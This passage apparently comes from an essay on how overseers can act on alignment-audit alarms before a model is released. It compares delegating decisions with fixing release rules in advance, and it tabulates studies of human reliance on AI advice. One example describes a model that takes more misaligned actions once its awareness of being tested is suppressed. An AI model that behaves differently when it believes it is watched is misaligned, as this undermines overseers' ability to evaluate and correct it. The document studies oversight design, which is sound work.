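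However, full delegation means accepting wrong findings along with correct ones. An overseer who knew that a software bug had caused a false alarm couldn't act on that knowledge. People may also resist delegation, since participants in the study by Park and colleagues were much more likely to refuse all AI advisers when the adviser would act for them.

### Rules fixed in advance

Overseers could instead keep the decision but agree beforehand on what would stop a release, so that nobody has to decide afterwards how much a finding matters. For example, they might hold back any model that takes more misaligned actions than its predecessor once researchers suppress its recognition that it is being tested. On the invented temptations, the final Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed and an earlier version would have failed.

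Research on other decisions suggests why the timing is important. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assess male and female applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. People tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the favoured gender had. When they committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. Executives who want to launch a model could similarly decide, after an alarm, that this kind of finding was never very important.

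In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw studied people who keep investing in a failing project. People were less likely to do this if they had set minimum targets in advance and planned to change course if the project missed them. The experiment didn't involve advice from a tool, but the participants had a reason to favour one outcome.

AI developers already use such rules for dangerous capabilities. Their safety frameworks set capability levels at which a model needs stronger protections, so developers don't have to invent a standard after seeing the results. Rules about a model's internals leave more to judgement. Google's rule for deploying a possibly misaligned model requires dangerous propensities to be "very unlikely", and overseers could disagree about how much any one finding affects that likelihood.

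A fixed rule also works only if the company keeps it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold. A company can have good reasons to revise a rule, particularly one written before people understood the technology, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from an excuse. People may also disagree about whether a model has met the condition, as METR did when it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A numerical rule leaves less room for such disagreement.

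The rule must also require the analysis. If an alarm automatically stops a release but a missing report doesn't, executives who want to release the model have a reason not to commission the report.

A rule that stops every flagged model treats correct and false alarms alike, just as full delegation does. A better rule would stop a release only if the alarm also passed a specified check. Suppose 90% of correct alarms and 20% of false ones would pass. Among the same 1,000 models, this rule would block about 41 dangerous models instead of 45, but only 19 safe ones instead of 95. Overseers could agree to this tradeoff before they knew which model it would affect.

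### How the interventions compare

| Intervention | Effect when the advice is right | Effect when the advice is wrong | Who was tested | How close to a deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first (Fogliato and colleagues) | Accuracy 94% instead of 96% | Accuracy 66% instead of 62% | 19 veterinary radiologists | Professional judgement, but many routine cases |
| Delay or extra step (*To Trust or to Think*) | Accuracy about 67% instead of 72% | Accuracy 27% instead of 8% | 199 online participants | Far: ingredients in meals |
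| Questions about an AI's plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change | 214 online participants | Somewhat close: approving a document, but with low stakes |
| Explanation that is cheap to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Not reported separately; overall accuracy rose in hard mazes | Fewer wrong answers accepted in hard mazes | Online participants, 340 in the main comparison | Far: mazes with a visible right answer |
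| Repeated advice (Schultze and colleagues) | Good advisers improved later first estimates | Poor advisers did no significant harm | 160 students in the third experiment | Far: distances between cities |
| Adjustable forecasts (Dietvorst and colleagues) | More people used the model, and forecasts improved overall | Not separated from the effect of right forecasts | People forecasting test scores | Far: many forecasts with low stakes |
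| Hiding wrong advice (Jabbour and colleagues) | Not the focus; the filter hid a few correct predictions | Part of the lost accuracy returned, but clinicians missed more treatments | 259 clinicians | Serious decisions, but about written cases |
| Dividing the decision | All correct findings count on the delegated question | All wrong findings count too | No overseers | Untested |
| Rules fixed in advance | Correct findings count if they meet the rule | Wrong findings count if they meet the rule | People judging job applicants or failing projects | Similar temptation to change the standard, but no AI advice |
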